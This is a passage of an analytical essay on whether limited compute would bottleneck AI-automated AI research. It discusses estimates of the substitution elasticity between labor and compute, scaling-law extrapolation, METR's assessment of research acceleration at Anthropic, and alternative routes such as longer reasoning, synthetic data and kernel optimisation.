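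Anthropic's spending in 2025 suggests a similar range. Epoch AI puts the company's total expenses at about $9.7 billion. Subtracting the cost of serving customers and the $4.1 billion spent on research and development compute leaves $2.9 billion. Even if all of that went to research staff, compute would make up 59% of research spending, unless the total excludes a large amount of pay in shares. Some of the compute went to final training runs, so its share of spending on research alone would be lower.

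### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of historical data would add little and that researchers should run experiments. One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much the teams discover. Random assignment would remove both the shared trend and the problem of simultaneity. Ho and Whitfill don't expect this experiment to settle everything, because only someone with enough compute for a frontier training run could check whether the discoveries work at that scale.

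Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary both labor and compute. Because this is expensive with human researchers, they suggest using AI labor instead. Their survey of research managers about doubling researchers, compute or both is cheaper still.

The three answers are enough to calculate σ. If the speed-up from doubling researchers times the speed-up from doubling compute equals the speed-up from doubling both, σ is 1. If the product is smaller, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. If it is larger, σ is above 1 and they are substitutes. For example, a manager who answers 1.2 for researchers, 1.4 for compute and 1.8 for both gives a product of 1.68 and a σ of about 0.6. If the last answer were 1.7, σ would be about 0.9. Because such a small change in one answer moves σ so much, the survey would need many managers, and it would still measure their beliefs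 rather than actual speed-ups.

Research environments for AI agents now make some of these comparisons affordable. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI agent a research budget to divide among generating data, training models and evaluating them. An experimenter can measure the returns to a larger budget by changing the total while holding everything else fixed. To estimate σ, the experimenter would also have to charge the agent for its thinking and vary the price of thinking relative to training. This would reproduce Whitfill and Wu's method with prices set at random.

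In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) come closer to measuring substitution. They gave AI models eight research problems and at most 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for each attempt. The model designs the experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. The model's score is a compute multiplier, where a score of 2 means that it needs half the chip time of the best human expert to reach the same result.

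On six of the problems, they also varied how much one model, Anthropic's Opus 5.0, thought between experiments. More thinking raised its multiplier. In the most extreme setting, the model had to keep thinking until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier was then 1.38 times as high as at its normal maximum, so the extra thinking replaced about 28% of the chip time. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which means the true saving could be more than half or nothing.

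Thinking can also replace an experiment if the researcher can predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

These results show that labor can replace some compute, but they don't measure how quickly the savings shrink as thinking becomes abundant, which depends on σ. Repeating the test with different limits on both thinking and chip time would provide the same three comparisons as the managers' survey, but from measured results. The test would still cover only experiments that fit on one chip.

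## Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

Results from a single chip are useful to a laboratory only if they also hold for models that take tens of thousands of chips to train. If they do, experiments can stay small while the models grow. If researchers have to test each idea near full scale, experiments become more expensive with each larger generation of models. The two regressions on laboratory spending, which estimate σ at 2.58 and at about 0, differ mainly in which of these two cases they assume.

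### Turning compute into a number of experiments

Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments is

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

If a run a thousandth the size of the largest one gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000.

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute beyond its final training runs. The final run of GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices. If all of the $4.5 billion went to experiments, it would have paid for about 11 the size of that run, 1,100 at a hundredth of the size, or 11,000 at a thousandth, at $400,000 each.

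A constant x, however large, doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ or their conditions for an explosion, but an x that rises as models grow could. Suppose the next model takes ten times the compute. If the $400,000 experiment still gives the right answer, x rises to 10,000 and the laboratory can run as many experiments as before on the same research budget. If the experiment has to stay at a thousandth of full size, it now costs $4 million.

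Even a single increase in x would raise the ceiling on research speed, which is proportional to E when σ is below 1. If AI researchers learned to get reliable answers from runs a tenth as large, the ceiling would rise tenfold, even at σ = 0.

More efficient algorithms don't raise E by themselves, because the largest training runs benefit equally. The laboratory could avoid this for a while by not making its models more capable. Each gain in efficiency would then reduce the compute needed for each experiment and let the laboratory run more AI researchers, though not smarter ones.

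### What small runs can predict

The best evidence for small experiments comes from scaling laws. When researchers train the same kind of model at several sizes, its prediction error, or loss, falls along a regular curve:

loss = L₀ + B × C^(−α)

C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Researchers can choose between two designs by fitting a curve to small runs of each, extending both curves to the planned size and picking the design with the lower predicted loss.

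Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. None of their models had more than 29 million parameters, but even at this size the transformer's advantage grew as loss fell. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips.

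Many ideas that proved useful in large models also started with experiments that used little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The experiments for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4o.

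Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed the ideas at scale. They show that people can come up with an idea and first test it with little compute, but not that a laboratory could safely build its next model around it.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models rather than more data. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the earlier models. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the 2020 advice takes about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 operations, 7 times as much at 10^23, and about 45 times as much at 10^25. A direct comparison at 10^20 operations would therefore have made the mistake look minor.

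### Improvements that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues studied how much of past progress came from improvements like these, whose benefit grows with compute. They removed newer components from a small transformer, such as its activation function or normalization method, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of these components saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so testing ideas one at a time can mislead at any scale.

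They then trained old and new transformers at a range of sizes. Both improved with compute at almost the same rate, so a small test of the newer components would have roughly predicted their benefit in large models. This was not true of the switch from LSTMs to transformers or the correction of Kaplan's advice.

When extended to the training compute of leading models in 2023, the curves imply that training became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the total gain was about 20-fold. Efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year at the frontier and 1.3 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite slightly higher rates, 2.5 and 1.5, with a similar gap.

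These totals are very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two values of α by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between about 500 and 36,000, and an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions are extrapolated to about a million times that amount. If the extrapolation is reliable, the study shows that a series of small runs can identify an improvement that matters mainly at scale. If it isn't, we don't know how much of past progress depended on scale.

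Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some algorithms may look worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. The opposite also happens. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering training data helped when compute was scarce, but not filtering at all was best with enough compute.

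Reinforcement learning may be even harder to test in small models. A model that learns from its own successful answers can't learn until it sometimes succeeds. If a small model never solves the problems, its results show no trend to extrapolate to larger models. Forethought thinks such training probably depends strongly on scale, but knows of no conclusive evidence.

Scale dependence can slow progress on fixed chips even if small experiments predict everything correctly. An algorithm whose advantage grows with training compute yields no further gains once training compute stops growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the frontier, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. If the same correction applied to the returns to research, r, the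 estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to about 1.0.

Other corrections go the other way. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress is about tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when gains from better data and later training stages are included. That would roughly double r and cancel the previous correction. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale, but nobody has measured this well. Forethought adds that today's much larger computers may have made new kinds of algorithms practical that researchers have barely explored, so past progress at a small fixed scale could understate what is possible now. Epoch AI's article still concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, and gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

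### Whether the past decade settles the matter

Tom Davidson argues against the near-frontier view in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Davidson says that algorithmic progress should have slowed down if such experiments were the bottleneck, and that it hasn't.

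The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen by about a fifth each year. The shortage is less clear for a single laboratory. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year from late 2022. Barnett cites a 1.3-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar. At that rate, OpenAI's compute would have grown about 4.8-fold a year, enough to keep up with training runs. GPT-5 also took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, which left more compute for other uses relative to the size of the run.

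Research staff also grew, which could have made up for having fewer experiments. Suppose that over ten years the number of near-frontier experiments halved while staff grew a hundredfold, or 1.6-fold a year, which is slower than staff have recently grown at OpenAI and Anthropic. With γ = 0.5 at the start, research effort would have halved at σ = 0, stayed the same at σ = 0.5, doubled at σ = 0.7 and risen sevenfold at σ = 1.

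None of these increases is enough to explain steady progress. With r at 1.89, research effort would have to grow more than 300-fold for efficiency to triple every year for ten years. Even if laboratories were very short of staff at the start, with γ at 0.1, effort would have risen only about 60-fold at σ = 1. So either researchers learned a lot from experiments that shrank relative to the largest models, as Davidson thinks, or new ideas contributed less than the measured progress suggests.

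Gundlach and colleagues' results support the second explanation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023. But this estimate is an average over the whole period, so it can't show that progress never slowed. The estimate also counts the growing advantage of the transformer as progress, even in years when nobody found anything comparable. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improved design. Their efficiency rises 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't rise at all compared with standard transformers.

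If this explains most of the record, discovery could have slowed as the near-frontier view predicts, and Davidson's argument fails. It would also make rapid progress on fixed chips less likely, because much of the past gain came from larger training runs. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little.

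### Experiments that grow more slowly than models

Useful experiments could also grow with the largest models, but more slowly. Barnett found that the compute used for each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost no compute. The 95% interval runs from 1.86 to 3.38, so even its upper end is below the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute for notable training runs.

We can extend the law of motion to see what this would mean with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose the effective compute of a useful experiment (its compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A) is proportional to the largest model's effective compute raised to the power e. If e = 1, experiments have to grow in proportion to the models, while if e = 0, they can stay at the same capability and need less compute as algorithms improve.

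With fixed chips, the number of useful experiments then grows in proportion to A^(1−e), while AI labor grows in proportion to A. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two eventually limits progress, so progress keeps accelerating only if r exceeds 1/(1−e). This threshold is 1 at e = 0, 2 at e = 0.5 and 5 at e = 0.8, and no r is high enough at e = 1.

If efficiency triples every year, Barnett's trend means that the effective compute of experiments grew 7.6-fold a year and that of the largest models about 12-fold, which implies an e of about 0.8. Few published estimates of r are close to 5. But the trend measures how much compute researchers used rather than how much they needed, and they probably used more partly because they had more. Barnett expects that in a shortage they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. However, the true e could also be higher than 0.8, because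 the data omit most full-scale tests.

Chan and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the evidence on compute bottlenecks was mixed. They accept that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they think it is unclear whether experiments do. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and further research might improve these extrapolations. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much compute limits their progress and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labor.

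Laboratories could use their own records to test whether experiments must grow with the largest models. For each idea they tested at several sizes, they could find the smallest run that correctly predicted whether it would help the final model. Small experiments would be enough if that size stayed the same over several generations of models, but the near-frontier view would be right if it grew as fast as the models. Spending totals alone wouldn't settle the question, because they don't show how large an experiment has to be.

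Laboratories have little reason to run a large test of an idea that failed a small one, so ideas that help only at scale are probably missing from existing records. To find out how common these ideas are, a laboratory would have to pick some rejected ideas at random and test them in large models.

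## What reported speed-ups inside laboratories imply

AI has already multiplied research labor in some laboratories, much faster than hiring could. Other inputs must be holding research back if labor has grown severalfold and progress has barely sped up, but not if progress has sped up nearly as much as labor has grown. A forecaster who knew both the growth in labor and the speed-up in progress could therefore work out the elasticity of substitution, σ, for any given γ.

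Suppose AI gives a laboratory four times the labor, compute stays fixed, and the two start with equal shares of the budget (γ = 0.5). Research then runs 1.6 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 1.9 times at σ = 0.83 and 2.0 times at σ = 1. A laboratory that measured a doubling might be able to rule out σ = 0.5. But nobody can measure progress well enough to tell 1.9 from 2.0, so the laboratory couldn't tell whether σ is below 1, in which case fixed compute would limit the speed-up no matter how much labor AI added.

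Growth in compute makes the comparison harder still. Staff and chips were already growing before AI sped up research, so the comparison depends on how far each input has risen above its earlier trend. In the illustration, a 1.9-fold speed-up fits either σ = 0.5 with compute a quarter above trend or σ = 0.83 with compute on trend.

### How much labor AI has added

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI raised the value of their work and, separately, how much it sped them up. The workers put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Cunningham and colleagues give the range of gains in this survey as 1.4 to 2 times. The speed-up can overstate the gain in value, because people use AI for tasks it does quickly but that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

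The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gives a higher figure, with staff reporting that they were about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, would rather hear from employees who clearly understand the different kinds of productivity gain. METR (2026) also gave little weight to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. People can even misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

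Records of code avoid this problem but have others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in the years up to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI sped up nothing else. If σ between coding and other work is 1, producing eight times as much code makes them 2.8 times as productive overall. The figure is 2.7 at σ = 0.5 and 2.9 at σ = 2, so it hardly depends on this σ. At σ = 0.5, researchers move time from coding to other work as coding gets faster, so AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code.

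In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa concludes that Anthropic's researchers are probably more than twice as productive, but he lists several ways he could be wrong. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same job. If it writes exactly twice as much, the productivity multiplier falls from 2.8 to 2. Researchers may also be producing a lot of code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as their earlier code, or writing code because it has become fun.

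### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most thorough outside estimate of the gain in progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

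The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

The result also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to start. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's earlier estimates, in which growth speeds up 1.86-fold if the faster trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6.

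METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This finding bears more directly on σ than anything else in the assessment, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

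The index could rise faster for reasons other than AI labor. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index started rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was doing little research then. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess too.

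Anthropic's internal estimate was similar. In August the company said in the public version of a document that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

### Working back from progress to labor

Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labor it would take to double the pace of AI progress, as METR estimates has happened. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Because progress also comes from larger training runs, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate and AI's share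 of the gain are both uncertain. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, labor has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because several months of faster progress have used up easy ideas and it now takes more labor to keep the same pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

The match only weakly supports σ = 1, because a gain of 12 times also fits lower values of σ. The table shows how much labor each speed-up in software would need, with γ = 0.5, compute on its old trend, and no adjustment for used-up ideas.

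| σ | Software 2× as fast | Software 2.5× as fast | Software 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | unlimited | impossible | impossible |
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 12 | 26 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

If labor has grown 12-fold, σ is about 0.55 if software is improving twice as fast, 0.7 if it is improving 2.5 times as fast, and 0.83 if it is improving 3 times as fast. If labor has grown only fourfold, a twofold speed-up requires σ = 1, a 2.5-fold speed-up requires perfect substitutes, and no value of σ allows a threefold speed-up. Because both gains are uncertain, the possible values of σ cover nearly every view in the debate.

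A tenfold gain in labor is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's record of automated work. The share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If people do the rest and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, automating 26% of the work can multiply labor by at most 2.2. At the same elasticity, a tenfold gain would require AI to do at least 59% of the work. Either AI also contributes a great deal to the work that people supervise closely, or the staff's reports are too high.

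In April, Anthropic expected other inputs to hold research back severely. Greenblatt quotes its estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. If Anthropic meant ten times the fourfold gain, or 40 times the labor, its estimate implies a σ between about 0.5 and 0.7 with γ = 0.5. Greenblatt guessed that five times the labor would be enough. If the pace has doubled with 12 times the labor or less, Anthropic's estimate was too pessimistic.

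Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a doubling driven by labor rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. It would certainly rule out σ = 0.3 with γ = 0.67, since with those values even unlimited labor would speed up research by only about a fifth. But Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck somewhat later. The assessment changed his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly, and did much more to persuade him that AI will soon be able to do all of the research.

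Even this limited conclusion assumes that labor caused the doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, either 3.5 times the labor or twice the labor with twice the compute would double the pace of software progress. We could not infer σ from the second case, because σ doesn't matter when both inputs double.

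Anthropic's compute seems to have risen above its old trend. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the third-quarter figure that You reports implies growth of about fivefold a year since then. At that rate, compute would be about a quarter above trend after a year, as in the illustration. The comparison is rough because these totals include the cost of serving customers, and research compute may have grown faster or slower.

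### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

Twice the old pace could be the beginning of self-sustaining acceleration or a gain that fades as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues test for this with a condition that has three factors:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the returns to research, and u is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The factor 6.5 converts improvements in algorithmic efficiency into index points. For example, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

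They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. The condition then holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. A gain of one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and with r = 1, research effort has to rise by the same 15% to maintain the growth rate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that u has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI had no effect on productivity at the start of this period and use the fourfold gain from the Mythos survey for the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so on these figures acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

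The survey is the weakest input. It relies on employees' guesses, and it measures labor, while u refers to research effort as a whole. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, four times the labor only doubles effort, which lowers u to about 4%. However, an average over 16 points hides any recent acceleration in productivity growth. If productivity had risen only 1.3-fold over the first eight points, it would have risen by 15% with each of the last eight.

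The estimate of r matters just as much. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's broader estimate suggests, while inputs triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% figure would then exceed the threshold, but the 4% figure still would not. The 6.5 figure is better measured, but it comes from the effect of training compute on the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. If some algorithms help only in larger training runs, they add fewer points when training compute is fixed, and the threshold rises.

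More recent figures don't clearly change the result. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. Even if Cotra's tenfold gain in labor all came within one year, it would amount to about 8% per index point, and less once converted from labor to effort. Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains had not reached the threshold, but thought newer systems were probably approaching it.

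Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate u, without surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that a model one point better is worth 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of research spending gives u. Even at 30%, inference would have to take about half of research spending for u to reach 15%. Laboratories don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

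Inference's share of the budget could rise as AI replaces human staff, but σ limits how far. If σ is 1 and γ is 0.5, human and AI labor together get half the budget, so inference could reach the required half only if AI did all the research. If σ is below 1, labor's share shrinks as AI makes labor abundant, and inference would never reach half. Acceleration could then sustain itself only if r is well above 1 or better models add more to research than the older trade-off implies.

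## Moving progress to inputs that are less scarce

A shortage of compute for experiments stops progress only if every route to better AI needs those experiments. The CES function with σ below 1 describes research that needs all its inputs, so the scarcest input limits progress. Forethought calls this a "weakest link" formula and contrasts it with a "strongest link" view, in which a laboratory needs only one of several routes to work. Each route has its own σ, and laboratories would shift their effort to the one that makes the best use of abundant labor.

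Suppose nine-tenths of a laboratory's progress comes from work with large experiments, which could go at most twice as fast even with unlimited labor. The other tenth comes from work where σ is 1 and γ is 0.5. If labor on both kinds of work increases a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, the experimental work goes twice as fast and the other work 32 times as fast. Total progress is then five times as fast, and most of it comes from the work that used to contribute only a tenth. If every improvement needed both kinds of work in fixed proportions, progress would only double.

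When one input is scarce, AI progress could continue by routes that need less of it. These are testing ideas in smaller experiments, having models reason for longer, training on AI-generated data, training existing models further, making software more efficient, and taking chips from other uses. The argument fails if all these routes need the same scarce input, or if the ones that remain open soon run out of improvements.

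### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models use extra inference compute on each question. Epoch AI found that on three science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models did about as well as ordinary models would have with ten times the pre-training compute.

The newest estimate of the exchange rate comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026), which compared how many tokens the best models needed to reach the same score on a set of hard science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match these counts. Both figures fall within the 10-to-100-fold range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023.

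Compute use probably rises less than token use. If developers follow the Chinchilla advice, a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about a third of the size and uses about a third as much compute per token. Generating 14 times the tokens would then take about 4.5 times the compute, and 25 times the tokens would take about 8 times.

Using more tokens can substitute for training compute only within limits. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute score higher at any given number of tokens. The rate of substitution also depends on the task. OpenAI trained the larger of two open models with nine times the compute of the smaller. The larger model gained five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service agents.

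A laboratory can also ask a small model the same question many times. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 92% chance of giving at least one right answer in 50 attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model for this kind of use is much smaller, and trained on much more data, than the Chinchilla advice recommends. The paper tested this only on simple tasks and on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and something can pick out the right answer. A review of such studies, *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), warns against concluding that a fixed amount of inference can always replace a larger model.

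For the strongest models, a lack of information may matter more than a lack of thinking time. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) compared ways to help AI agents stuck on a task. Extra computation raised the weakest model's score by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did almost nothing for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the states that were hard for every model, extra information raised every model's score by 0.12 to 0.25. If AI research is similar, a strong AI researcher that gets stuck will often need an experimental result that longer reasoning won't replace.

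Longer reasoning also uses the same chips as everything else, so a laboratory that makes its AI researchers reason ten times as long can run only a tenth as many of them. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord expects growth in inference to reduce the impact of the first human-level models, because each copy would cost more to run.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows how much a laboratory can gain by trading training compute against inference compute. If a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, and using ten times as much on training lets it serve its users equally well with a tenth of the inference compute, it can use 10 units on each and reduce the total from 101 to 20. Once the two amounts are equal, a further exchange in either direction uses more compute than it saves. The trade therefore frees a lot of compute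 only once, and only for a laboratory whose allocation is lopsided.

But the cost of reasoning falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that it falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year for a given level of capability. Reaching 27% on a test of difficult mathematics took 43 million tokens in April 2025 but 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. Ruiloba Portilla finds a median fall of 73-fold a year on another index, or 27-fold with a different averaging method that excludes an outlier. Prices also fall because chips improve and sellers compete. With the stock of chips fixed, only the contribution of better algorithms counts, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively puts at about threefold a year.

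### Data that AI can check

Public text written by people may already be running short. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how much developers overtrain their models, which means training a small model on more text than is optimal for its training compute so that it costs less to run. Epoch AI calculated that the text would last until 2027 with fivefold overtraining but only until 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. Meta overtrained one of its Llama 3 models tenfold. Chan and colleagues write that internet data will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028, but they rely on the same 2024 study, so this isn't separate evidence.

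Using smaller models to reduce the compute needed for reasoning makes the shortage of text worse. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size, relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size, is multiplied by about 0.58 each year. For the same training compute, a model 0.58 times the size trains on about 1.7 times as much text.

AI can write new text without limit, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. Developers therefore need a way to make the new data better than the model's usual output. In mathematics and programming, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeeded. A model can also think about a problem for a long time and then learn to give the same answer quickly. Genewein and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, which searched for better moves than its neural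 network would have picked and then trained the network on the results.

Both methods replace human text with inference compute. They work best where answers are easy to check. A proof checker can grade thousands of attempts in the time it takes to grow one cell culture for a biology experiment. Cunningham and colleagues add that better filtering of existing text seems to give a single boost, whereas the supply of tasks for later training can keep growing, and AI could help design them.

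### Further training of existing models

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on text, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It lets the developer improve the same model repeatedly instead of waiting for a new full training run.

At first, post-training could grow much faster than the supply of chips because it used so little compute. The Decoder reports that OpenAI trained its o3 model with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, four months after o1's release. At that pace, which is a thousandfold increase per year, post-training that starts at 1% of the compute used for initial training would catch up in eight months. After that, it couldn't grow much faster than the laboratory's total compute. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake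 the initial stage in compute, so much of the room for faster growth is now gone.

How much progress each further increase produces is disputed. Ord calculates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. The figure comes mainly from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the training compute raised it from 33% to 66%, about half the gain.

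Epoch AI replies that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axes, and that better training algorithms can change the slope. It cites a study in which one algorithm gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100, so his figure can't support a long-range forecast. Even at the better rate, post-training takes a great deal of compute, and it helps an AI researcher avoid the long wait for a new model more than it helps with the shortage of chips.

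### Making the same chips do more

Some improvements need no large experiment. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. To test a new one, an AI researcher can run it, check that the output is correct and time it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a model's computation.

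A faster kernel speeds up both experiments and AI researchers, so if it doubles the useful work of every chip, research effort doubles at any σ. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels already run at 50% of what the chips could do, research can at most double their speed. The world's stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months, so perfecting those kernels would add about as much computing power as seven months of new chips.

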